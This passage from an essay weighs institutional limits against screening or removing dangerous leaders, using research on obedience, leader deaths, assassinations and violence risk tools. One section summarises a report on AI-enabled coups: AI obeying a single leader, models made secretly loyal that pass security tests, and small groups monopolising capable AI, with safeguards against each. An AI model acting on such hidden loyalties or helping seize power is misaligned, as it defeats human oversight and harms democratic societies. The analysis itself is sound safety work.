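Stopping one dangerous person achieves little if a successor would continue the same war. On the institutional view, this is usually the case, because mass killing depends less on one person's character than on unchecked power, willing followers, an ideology that singles out victims and a crisis that makes killing seem necessary. A country should therefore worry more about what an office lets its holder do than about who gets into it.

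The philosopher Karl Popper made a classic case for limiting offices in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought political theorists should ask how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, and that they had been wrong since Plato to ask who should rule. Limits on an office apply to whoever holds it, so they require no predictions about particular people and produce no false positives. However, they also slow down leaders who would have used the extra power well.

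Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) offers some evidence for the role of crisis and ideology. Harff, a political scientist, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Six conditions together distinguished those 35 from the rest with 74% accuracy. They were the scale of the upheaval, earlier genocides, an exclusionary ideology, autocracy, an elite from an ethnic minority and little foreign trade. None describes a leader's personality, but Harff did not measure personality, so her results cannot show whether it would improve the predictions.

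### Followers

No dictator kills millions of people alone, and much of the debate about those who carry out the orders goes back to the trial of Adolf Eichmann, which began in Jerusalem in April 1961. Eichmann was the SS officer who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, described him in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) as a careerist, not a sadist or a fanatic. She wrote that he spoke in clichés and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view, and she called this "the banality of evil".

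Historians have since shown that Arendt was largely wrong about Eichmann himself. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on papers and recordings from his years in Argentina, where he told other Nazis that he regretted not having killed more Jews. The dull clerk he appeared to be in court was mostly a performance. David Cesarani's 2004 biography describes a man who became a committed antisemite partly through his work. These corrections undermine Arendt's account of thoughtless obedience, but they weaken the institutional view much less, because it always included ideology. A convinced Nazi need not be a psychopath, and Eichmann might well have shown no unusual callousness if tested when he joined the party in 1932.

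Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is better evidence about followers because it covers a whole unit. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had nearly 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg, and nobody had selected them for cruelty. Before its first massacre, at Józefów in Poland in 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen accepted at once. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads eventually got out of shooting, while the others went on killing.

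In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, an experimenter told a volunteer "teacher" to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts. When two other teachers, also actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. When two experimenters gave conflicting orders, nobody did. Milgram recruited similar people each time, so the setting seems to explain much of the difference.

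Psychologists still disagree about how to read these results. Gina Perry, who searched Milgram's archive for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from the script to press volunteers to continue, and that many later said they had doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis, she and her colleagues found that volunteers who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. If that finding holds, the 65% figure overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

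Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher accept that many of Milgram's participants went very far but doubt that they were simply obeying. Participants were least likely to continue when told they had no other choice, the prompt that sounded most like an order. Haslam and Reicher think people continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose. If they are right, a leader has to win followers over to a cause, so the leader's own abilities matter more than Milgram's account suggests.

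Milgram studied people who receive orders, so his results are weak evidence about the kind of person who gives them. Character probably mattered even for the followers, since 14 of the 40 men in the 1963 version stopped early in the same setting.

### How institutions select and restrain rulers

Political scientists have paid more attention to restraints on leaders. Joseph Schumpeter observed that democratic leaders have to compete for votes. Anthony Downs showed that, under certain conditions, this competition pulls candidates toward the voter in the middle, whatever they personally want. George Tsebelis studied "veto players", the institutions and parties whose agreement a leader needs to change policy. A president who needs the consent of a legislature, a court and a coalition partner has little room to act on a personal hatred.

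These restraints are incomplete. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) cites evidence that elected legislators still vote partly according to their own ideology. It also describes Max Weber's view that a charismatic individual can have a large effect only where bureaucracy or custom does not stand in the way. Weber's view gives supporters of screening a good reply, because it implies that individuals matter most where institutions are weak.

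A leader can also weaken the institutions meant to limit the office, because legal limits last only as long as someone is able and willing to enforce them. Germany had a constitution and an elected parliament when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. That March, after police had arrested many of the Communist deputies, the parliament voted to let his government make laws without it.

### Leaders who died by chance

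This dispute is hard to test by comparing countries with good and bad leaders, because leaders often lose power for reasons connected with how the country is doing. The economists Jones and Olken looked for changes of leader that happened by chance. In 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents, and they could use 57 of these deaths. The timing of a heart attack has little to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterward is probably due to the change of leader.

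For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. The next leader might be better or worse, so they looked at the size of the change and ignored its direction. If leaders make no difference, the change in growth, d, is just noise, with a variance of 2σ²/5, where σ² is the variance of annual growth in that country. This gives a test statistic:

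J = average of d² / (2σ²/5)

J should be close to 1 if leaders do not matter, and higher if they do. Jones and Olken could classify 51 of the 57 leaders by type of regime, with these results:

| Leaders who died | Deaths | J | Chance of a J this high if leaders do not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 5.7% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 1.9% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves, gave stronger evidence for leaders as a whole (a 1.7% chance of a result at least this strong if leaders had no effect). The effects are large. If one autocrat is a standard deviation better than another, growth is about 2.1 percentage points higher per year. The effect was especially clear among the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect it among the 15 whose countries had parties. They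 also checked that growth did not predict the deaths, and they found no unusual change in growth when they repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier.

These results support Weber's view fairly well. Individual autocrats matter a great deal, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. However, 22 deaths is a small sample, and the test can detect a leader's influence only if the successor governs differently. When a prime minister dies, a colleague from the same party often takes over and may govern in much the same way, so growth could stay the same even if prime ministers have a lot of influence.

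Economic growth is also a very different outcome from mass killing. Jones and Olken looked for changes in armed conflict after the deaths and found none, but conflicts are rare enough that their sample could easily have missed an effect. They add that democratic limits might have prevented disastrous economic policies such as Samora Machel's in Mozambique, but might also have blocked Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China.

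Even if leaders matter in general, it may be hard to tell which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders had contributed to growth and found that few contributions were statistically significant. They had hindsight, which a screening agency would not have.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Deaths from illness are weak evidence of what happens when someone deliberately removes a leader. To study this, Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected newspaper reports of assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. They left out coups and plots that the authorities uncovered in advance. They found 298 attempts, including 251 "serious" ones in which the attacker used the weapon, and 59 of these killed the leader.

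Assassination attempts tend to happen in troubled times, so a country where someone tries to kill the leader is likely to change even if the leader survives. But once the attacker has used a weapon, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off because bad weather had grounded his plane and he had to catch a train. In 1976, a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed bystanders. Countries where the leader narrowly survived therefore show roughly what would have happened elsewhere had the leader not been killed.

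This comparison is valid only if the two groups were alike beforehand. Jones and Olken checked eight characteristics, including democracy, war and the leader's age, and found a statistically significant difference only in population. One such difference in eight could easily be chance. They then compared the year before each attempt with later years:

| Outcome | Difference when the leader died, in percentage points | Standard error |
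|---|---|---|
| Autocracy becomes a democracy, 1 year later | +13 | 5.5 |
| The same, 10 years later | +19 | 7.9 |
| The same, 20 years later | +2 | 9.0 |
| Democracy becomes an autocracy, 1 year later | +1 | 8.3 |
| Intense war continues | −25 | 14 |
| Smaller conflict intensifies | +33 | 16 |
| Country at peace enters a war | −2 | 7 |

A rough 95% confidence interval for the first result, two standard errors either way, runs from 2 to 24 points, so killing an autocrat probably makes democracy more likely, though by an uncertain amount. The effect was still present after ten years but had faded by twenty. In democracies, the leader's death made no detectable difference to the type of regime.

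The results on war are weaker. Killing a leader appears to shorten intense wars, but the effect is only marginally significant, and it is not significant in the data since 1946, which contain few such wars. Smaller conflicts seem to have become worse when the leader died. The result on new wars is the most relevant to preemption. It shows no sign that killing a leader prevents them, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a useful reduction.

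The table also compares success only with failure, and an attempt may itself have effects. An autocrat who survives one might crack down on the opposition. To separate the two, Jones and Olken compared countries where an attempt took place with similar countries where none did. They call this analysis more speculative because attempts do not happen at random. It suggests that a successful attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by about 13 points and that a failed one lowers it by about 1 point, though the second effect could easily be zero. About a quarter of serious attempts succeed, so the average effect of trying is

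0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1

which is between 2 and 3 points. By their other measure, the share of later changes of leader that were lawful, the average effect was essentially zero.

### Removing the leaders of armed groups

Governments have killed or captured the leaders of insurgent and terrorist groups in many more cases. Researchers call this "leadership decapitation", and its results are mixed. Patrick Johnston, then a research fellow at Harvard, also compared successful attempts with failures, and found that governments that captured or killed insurgent leaders were more likely to win and that the fighting was more likely to decrease. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on 90 counterinsurgencies since the 1970s, removing leaders also makes a quick end to the conflict more likely.

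Jenna Jordan reached a less favorable conclusion using data on more than 1,000 removals in 180 terrorist groups. According to a roundtable on her book in TNSR (2021), the *Texas National Security Review*, she argues that groups with a bureaucracy, popular support and a strong ideology are more likely to survive. The institutional view stresses the same conditions for states. A review from NDU Press (2023) reports that she concludes removals sometimes work but are unlikely to have much effect on organizations such as al Qaeda or Hamas.

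Removing a leader can even increase violence. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) compared American drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that missed. Terrorist groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The increase was statistically significant in three of the next six months, when it ranged from 47.7% to 70.3%. Rigterink's preferred explanation is that leaders often restrain their followers, because they understand better which attacks will lose the group public support, and that a new leader has less control, at least at first. Attacks on civilians and attacks that the group did not claim increased most, which fits this explanation. If so, the leader of such a group may be less dangerous than the followers.

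Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently. A group can lose its war and still carry out more attacks for six months. But some findings conflict. Contrary to Johnston, a review in the Peace Science Digest reports no indication that removing a leader changes a government's chance of winning a civil war. It also reports that removing a leader ends a war with little risk of recurrence only if the government also wins militarily. According to a Miami Herald commentary on the 2026 Iran war, even the more favorable studies find only conditional gains, and heads of state are a harder case than militant leaders.

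### Why the successor matters

Removing a person prevents harm only if the successor or the situation would not produce the same harm anyway. To allow for this in the expected-harm rule, p × H × s > C, let r be the chance that the catastrophe happens even after a successful removal. The left side then becomes

(p − r) × H × s

Suppose that a leader has a 20% chance of ordering a massacre and the likely successor has a 15% chance. Removing the leader, even if it were certain to succeed, would prevent only a quarter of the expected harm. If the successor were more likely than the leader to order a massacre, removal would make things worse. Even a perfect psychopathy test could not measure the risk under the successor, because that risk depends on the successor, the army and the state of the country.

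In a recent example, the United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on February 28, 2026. Less than three weeks later, too soon to judge the long-term effects, Vatanka (2026) wrote in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime* that the regime had quickly replaced Khamenei with his son Mojtaba and that the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of the armed forces, had tightened its hold on power. PBS's *Israel is rapidly killing Iran’s top leaders* quotes a former Israeli intelligence official who thought the killings had at least changed the people in charge, if not the system.

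Jon Alterman, in CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States’ Iran Problem*, argues that rulers depend on networks of people with money and guns who will lose everything if the system falls. When a ruler dies, these people either keep the system going or fight over what remains. He cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that more than 40% of states where a foreign power imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. That figure needs to be compared with the rate in similar states without foreign intervention, since foreign powers may tend to intervene in countries already close to civil war. Alterman also gives counterexamples, including Germany and Japan after 1945 and Panama after 1989. In Germany and Japan, the victors did far more than remove a leader, since they occupied both countries and rebuilt their institutions.

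### Limiting offices when AI can replace followers

Most traditional limits on rulers depend on other people being able to refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can disobey, civil servants can resign or leak documents, and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, so that a very small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways that AI surpassing top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking would make a coup easier.

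A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. This need not begin as a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a dispute with a rival power. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

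Once AI systems do most of an AI company's research, the head of the company might also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would do the same to the one after it. Eventually the army might buy a system that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup.

The last danger is that a few people keep the most powerful AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons without employing anyone who might report them, or to hack the state's military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. The same AI could help an elected leader find legal weaknesses in the constitution.

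Forethought recommends safeguards against each danger:

| Danger | Human check that it weakens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys one leader | Soldiers and officials can refuse | Require AI to follow the law, buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no one direct enough of it for a coup |
| AI has a secret loyalty | Colleagues may notice and report a plot | Independent experts inspect the models, their training data and their code |
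| A few people control the best AI | Rivals have similar resources | Share capabilities with several independent groups and disclose what the systems can do |

None of these safeguards requires anyone to know who is malevolent. Forethought wants companies' security to hold even against their own senior executives. That would protect against a sadist, a fanatic or a well-meaning person who thinks the country needs saving, whereas a psychopathy test would be aimed mainly at the sadist.

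The safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing powerful AI with more groups makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but it also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, which is the problem that worries Bostrom. The person the safeguards are meant to restrain could also dismantle many of them, as happened with the German constitution in 1933. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove them while seizing power, but argues that one person could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight and terms of service that the technology itself enforces. It also suggests that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards might stop them from trying.

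## How well violence risk instruments predict

Screening and preemption, unlike limits on offices, depend on predicting what one person will do. Most of the evidence on such predictions comes from prisons and psychiatric hospitals, where officials must decide whom to release and researchers can later check who was violent. Prisoners and patients differ from politicians in many ways, but studies of them are a good place to start because a fairly large share of them become violent and official records capture much of that violence. If the instruments make many mistakes with these groups, they probably would not make fewer with candidates for office.

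### Patients whom doctors had called dangerous

In 1958, a New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of assault. The state later moved him from prison to a hospital for mentally ill prisoners. When his sentence ended in 1961, the state kept him there because its psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, partly by not giving him the jury trial that state law allowed other patients.

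The state then had to move 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary mental hospitals, where the staff were afraid of them. This gave researchers a rare chance to see what happened when a court overrode the doctors. *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (Steadman, 1973) followed the patients for about four years. Only 26 of the 967 (2.7%) went back to a hospital for the criminally insane, and about 20% had any record of assault, inside or outside hospital. Police arrested 21 of the 121 patients in the study's sample who returned to the community, and courts convicted nine, over an average of nearly two and a half years. If the doctors' opinion counts as a prediction of assault, its PPV was about 20%.

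The patients were 47 years old on average and had spent 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, so the doctors might have been right about the same people when they were younger. In the two years before the ruling, the doctors had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of those had a record of assault afterward. The approved men were about ten years older, which probably explains part of the difference. The doctors seem to have had some ability to rank patients by risk, but they greatly overestimated how high the risk was.

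Steadman looked for features that would have identified the 26 patients who went back. They were younger, averaging 33, and had more serious criminal histories. But more than 90% of the patients with the most serious histories never went back, so a serious history was little help in judging any one patient.

Later studies reported more favorable results for clinicians. Zeiss (1996) cites one by Lidz and colleagues in which 53% of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent had a violent incident within six months. Judging how well the clinicians predicted violence would also require the rate among patients they did not expect to be violent.

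### How the instruments work

Researchers developed structured tools in response to the poor record of unaided judgment, and more than 400 now exist. Most are either actuarial scales or guides to structured professional judgment.

With an actuarial scale, the rater scores a fixed list of items with preset weights and adds them up. A table or formula converts the total into a probability of offending, based on how often earlier people with the same score offended. *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?* explains that developers choose items mainly for their statistical association with the outcome, whether or not a theory accounts for it. One example is FoVOx, a 12-item Swedish tool for patients leaving forensic psychiatric care, which a court orders after a crime. Its items include sex, age, earlier violent crime, drug and alcohol problems, and whether the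 person had a job before admission.

Structured professional judgment gives the rater more freedom. In the best-known guide, the HCR-20, ten of the 20 items cover the person's history, such as past violence and trouble keeping a job. Five cover the person's present state, such as impulsivity and lack of insight, and five cover the future, such as stress and unrealistic plans. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, the rater gathers information on each risk factor, considers which ones matter in this case, works out how they might lead to violence, and draws up a plan to manage the risk. The rater also gives an overall rating, usually low, moderate or high. Critics object that raters combine the information informally. The process is also slow. A first HCR-20 assessment takes about 15 person-hours, according to *Assessment of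 violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*.

Too few leaders have committed mass killings for anyone to calculate the weights for a reliable actuarial scale. A committee could already write a structured guide for assessing candidates, but its predictions would be untested.

### How often a high-risk rating is right

The best-known summary of the evidence is *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012). It covers nine common tools, including the PCL-R, and combines 73 samples totalling almost 25,000 people from 13 countries. Over an average of four years, 23.7% of these people offended.

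For the tools meant to predict violence, Fazel and colleagues counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. Sensitivity was 92% and specificity was 36%. In the typical sample 32% of people went on to be violent, so for every 1,000 people the results would look roughly like this:

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Low risk | 26 | 245 | 271 |
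| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

About 40% of the flagged people are violent, and about 90% of the unflagged people are harmless. These figures are close to the median positive and negative predictive values that Fazel and colleagues report, 41% and 91%. The tools find nearly all the violent people, but they also flag most of those who would have harmed nobody, so almost three-quarters of the group is flagged.

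A moderate or high rating raises the odds of violence by less than half, because its likelihood ratio is only about 1.4 (92% divided by 64%). A low rating is much more informative, since it divides the odds by 4.5.

The tools for sexual offending had a lower median PPV, 23%. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support using any of these tools as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release, though they can sort people into rough groups.

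More recent work has not changed this picture much. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people who had left secure hospitals. They found enough good-sized independent studies to pool results on violent reoffending for only four tools:

| Tool | Studies pooled | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
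|---|---|---|---|
| H10 (the ten history items of the HCR-20) | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Static-99, designed for sexual offenders | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The ten history items did at least as well as the full HCR-20, so there is no sign here that the rater's views on a patient's present state and future plans improved the prediction. But the samples differ and the intervals overlap.

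In *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, Buchanan (2008) writes that past behavior is the most powerful predictor in actuarial tools. He expects such tools to miss most cases in which someone is violent for the first time. A politician who has never been physically violent would score low on most of them, even if he later ordered an army to use violence.

Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of poor analysis, particularly a failure to check calibration. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to offend. A tool that gives everyone twice their true risk can still rank them correctly, and the AUC would not reveal the error. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) tested a newer version of the VRAG on people in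 Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The tool ranked them well but substantially overestimated their risk of violence, much as the psychiatrists had with the Baxstrom patients.

Nearly all the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed also had a weakness that may make the tools look less accurate than they are: they relied on official records of new offenses. The police never learn about a lot of violence, so some people counted as false positives may have hurt someone without it being recorded.

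The newest tools have the same problems. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) tested FoVOx on 767 Swedish patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. The AUC was 0.69 after one year and 0.71 after two, down from 0.77 in the patients used to develop the tool. With a cut-off of 20% predicted risk over two years, specificity was 93% but sensitivity was only 22%, so the tool missed nearly four in five of the patients who went on to commit a violent crime. Lowering the cut-off to 5% raised sensitivity to 90% but reduced specificity to 35%. Most patients had a predicted risk below 10%, and there were so many of them that they accounted for a substantial share of the violence. An updated version had an AUC of 0.77, but the researchers measured this in the patients they had used to develop it, so it may well be lower in other patients.

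### How many people to detain

Because flagged people may be detained, researchers often report the number needed to detain, which is how many flagged people the state would have to lock up to stop one of them from being violent. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so a PPV of 41% means detaining about 2.4 people for each violent person stopped.

The idea became politically important in Britain in 1999, when the government proposed detaining people with no criminal convictions if clinicians judged them to have an antisocial personality disorder. *Presumed dangerous* (Watts, 1999) quotes the Sun's headline, "600 psychos to be locked up." According to *How personality became treatable*, the policy was partly a response to the 1996 murders of Lin and Megan Russell. The killer, Michael Stone, had a diagnosed personality disorder, and a hospital had discharged him the year before because he no longer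 qualified for compulsory detention.

The proposal is probably the closest a modern democracy has come to the preemption in the thought experiments, and it prompted researchers to estimate how many people the state would have to detain to prevent one violent act. In 2001, Alec Buchanan and Morven Leese reviewed 21 studies and put the number at six. Fazel and colleagues later estimated a median of two. They note that violence was about equally common in both sets of studies, but they included only structured instruments, which may account for some of the improvement.

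Both estimates come from groups in which violence is common. In his 2008 article, Buchanan showed what happens as it becomes rarer, using a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 63% from a study of the VRAG:

| Share of the group who are violent | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|
| 17% (any violence in a year, from a community survey) | 3.5 |
| 10% | 5 to 6 |
| 3.6% (serious assault within six months, among patients in a drug trial) | 15 |

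For the bottom row of the table, Buchanan calculates that a 20% increase in sensitivity would reduce the number of people the state needs to detain only from 15 to 13, because most of them come from the large harmless group. Only higher specificity reduces the number of harmless people detained. Raising specificity from 63% to 90% would lower the total to about five. None of the tools that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reached 90% for violent reoffending. In the few studies that reported specificity, it ranged from 55% to 85%.

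The number needed to detain leaves out how long detention lasts, and it assumes that detention works. It is also of little use for judging milder measures. Locking up 15 people to prevent one serious assault is very hard to defend, but offering 15 people extra appointments or drug treatment might be worthwhile even if 14 of them would never have hurt anyone.

### Personality disorders and psychopathy

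Supporters of screening care more about character than about age or criminal record, so studies of personality disorders are more relevant to them. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* (Chow, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 studies. Of 76,647 people with a personality disorder, 9.4% were violent, compared with 2.0% of more than six million people in the general population. The difference is large, but anyone who used the diagnosis to predict violence would be wrong about roughly nine in ten of the people flagged.

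The risk of violence varies a great deal between disorders. Chow and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of violence in people with and without a disorder. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For antisocial personality disorder the ratio was 7.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 11.5. Some of this link exists because the diagnostic criteria include repeated lawbreaking and fights. Drugs and alcohol also affect the ratio, which was 3.9 in studies that adjusted for substance use disorders and 10.8 in studies that did not.

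Narcissistic personality disorder is more relevant to politicians, but Chow and colleagues had only one study of it. That study gave an odds ratio of 2.6, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.8, which was not statistically significant. Narcissists' odds of violence may be several times higher than other people's or no higher at all. The studies also measured violence that people committed themselves, whereas a president can start a war without personally committing any violence.

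The PCL-R, which measures psychopathy, has a longer record. Buchanan cites a 1990s study in which it had an AUC of 0.72 for violence, about as good as tools designed to predict violence. Fazel and colleagues grouped it with another scale as a predictor of any crime, and 52% of the people these two tools flagged went on to offend. Ogonah and colleagues found 13 studies of the PCL-R in patients who had left secure hospitals, but too few were suitable to pool. A shorter screening version had an AUC of 0.67 for any new offense, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.77. Psychopathy scores therefore help predict whether people who have already offended will offend again, but not accurately enough to judge an individual case.

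It is less clear which part of the PCL-R score predicts reoffending. Buchanan thinks that criminal history, or items that stand in for it, probably provides much of the predictive power of actuarial instruments, and the PCL-R includes such items. The people who most worry Althaus and Baumann may have no criminal record, so we can learn very little about them from a study of how well total PCL-R scores predict reoffending among prisoners.

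### Tools for violent extremism

Dictators, like terrorists, have often killed for an ideology, so tools for assessing extremists might be a better model for screening leaders than tools for ordinary offenders. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 people in total, found in a search that ran to the end of 2021.

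None of the 20 studies tested prediction prospectively. In every test of whether scores were linked to violence, the researchers worked backward from cases whose outcome was already known. One tool, the TRAP-18, did well in such tests, with an average correlation of 0.62 between scores and outcomes, though results varied widely between studies. Most of the samples came from public sources such as news reports and biographies. Journalists look much harder for warning signs in the lives of people who have carried out attacks than in the lives of people who have not, so this evidence could make a useless tool look good.

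Raters also agreed less in real use. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings but was as low as 0.47 in one of the two field studies. They add that extremist violence is rare, which increases the number of false positives. They still consider the tools useful as checklists of what to ask about, but advise against basing security decisions on them alone.

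### Who does the scoring

Most of these instruments need a human rater, and the rater may have an interest in the result. In some American states, prosecutors can ask a court to confine a sex offender as a "sexually violent predator" after the prison sentence ends, and each side hires its own expert. Palo Alto University reports in a training article on the PCL-R that prosecution experts in such cases gave scores averaging about 24, while defense experts gave the same people about 18. Lawyers might have produced this gap by choosing experts who were known to be harsh or lenient.

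Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled this out with an experiment. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop in return for some paid consulting. Weeks later, 108 of these experts met a real lawyer and scored case files on two standard instruments. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense, but they all received the same four files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

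The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. At the largest gap, 0.85 standard deviations, the average prosecution-side expert scored the offender higher than about 80% of defense-side experts did. The bias was much stronger on the PCL-R, the more subjective instrument, than on the Static-99R, which mostly records facts such as age and past convictions. Murrie stressed that not every expert was biased and that most try to be objective.

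Fixed scoring rules do not remove the problem, because experts also choose how to present a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues of 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defense were more likely to favor reporting a score in the way that makes the risk look lowest.

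These experts had only a consulting fee at stake. An examiner who could remove a candidate from a presidential election would face much more pressure. A measure of callousness also relies heavily on the kind of subjective judgment that was easiest to bias.

The published research may also be biased. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared studies by a tool's designers with studies by independent researchers. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags an offender divided by the odds that it flags a non-offender. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. For a test that is equally accurate with offenders and non-offenders, this twofold gap is the difference between classifying 71% and 64% of people correctly.

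Designers can earn money from manuals, training and court work, and none of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest. Designers may also get better results because they train their raters better, in which case their studies show how the tool performs at its best. Two earlier reviews had found no effect of designers' involvement on results, but co-designers of two of the tools wrote one review, and designers of other tools supervised the other. Fazel has since helped to develop the updated FoVOx, so the same caution applies to its results. The comparison included no designers' studies of the PCL-R, so it gives no estimate of the bias for that instrument.

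### What defenders of the instruments reply

Defenders of risk instruments say that critics compare them with perfect prediction, when the real alternative is a clinician's unaided opinion. There is good evidence that the instruments do better than clinicians. Buchanan found that actuarial methods had outperformed clinical ones in studies from 1970 to 2000, and Fazel and colleagues prefer structured tools because they are also more reliable and transparent. A parole board has to decide whether to release a prisoner, so it needs some estimate of the risk, and even a mediocre instrument is useful if it predicts better than a clinician would.

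Fazel and colleagues also point out that doctors accept similar accuracy when predicting heart disease. AUCs for the Framingham score, a standard tool for this, range from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, while the violence risk tools in their review had typical AUCs of 0.66 to 0.74. They concede that the consequences differ. A false positive for heart disease may lead a patient to take an unnecessary pill, but one for violence may keep someone in prison for extra years.

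Another defense is that prevention can make an accurate tool look inaccurate. If staff treat or supervise the people it flags, some who would have become violent will not, and researchers will count those predictions as errors. Fazel and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing prospective studies, in which staff could have acted on the scores, with retrospective ones. They found no difference in accuracy, but they say only clinical trials could settle the question.

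Another reason the tools might improve, according to Buchanan, is that researchers often test them on people who are already much alike. For example, a criminal record cannot distinguish between prisoners who all have one. But he also suspects that accuracy may have a limit, because whether someone becomes violent may depend partly on chance events, such as whom they happen to meet. If so, no amount of information about that person would make the prediction certain.

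The argument for using risk instruments because they outperform unaided clinical judgment is less persuasive when applied to elections, since no clinician currently decides who may run for president. An instrument would add a clinical opinion to a decision that voters make without one, rather than replace a worse clinical opinion.

The tools' best-supported use is identifying people at low risk. Fazel and colleagues calculate from the tools' median negative predictive value of 91% that a hospital could discharge about ten people rated low risk before one was violent. This is useful in a group where about a third of people will be violent, because the hospital can release some patients sooner and concentrate on the others. Almost all candidates for office are at low risk of ordering a massacre, so voters would learn almost nothing from a low rating.

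## False positives when the outcome is very rare

Prisons and secure hospitals are fairly easy settings for risk instruments because violence is common there. In the typical sample that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, about a third of people became violent. Very few politicians will ever order a massacre, and when an outcome is that rare, most of the people flagged will be harmless, even if the test is much better than existing ones. Agencies looking for spies and doctors trying to prevent suicide have the same problem, and researchers have studied both cases.

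### When a valid test does worse than a blanket guess

Meehl and Rosen (1955) pointed out in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a valid test can produce more mistakes than no test. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a condition, someone who declares every patient healthy without examining them will be right 95% of the time. By their standard, a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than that.

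The share of people whom a test classifies correctly is its hit rate. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

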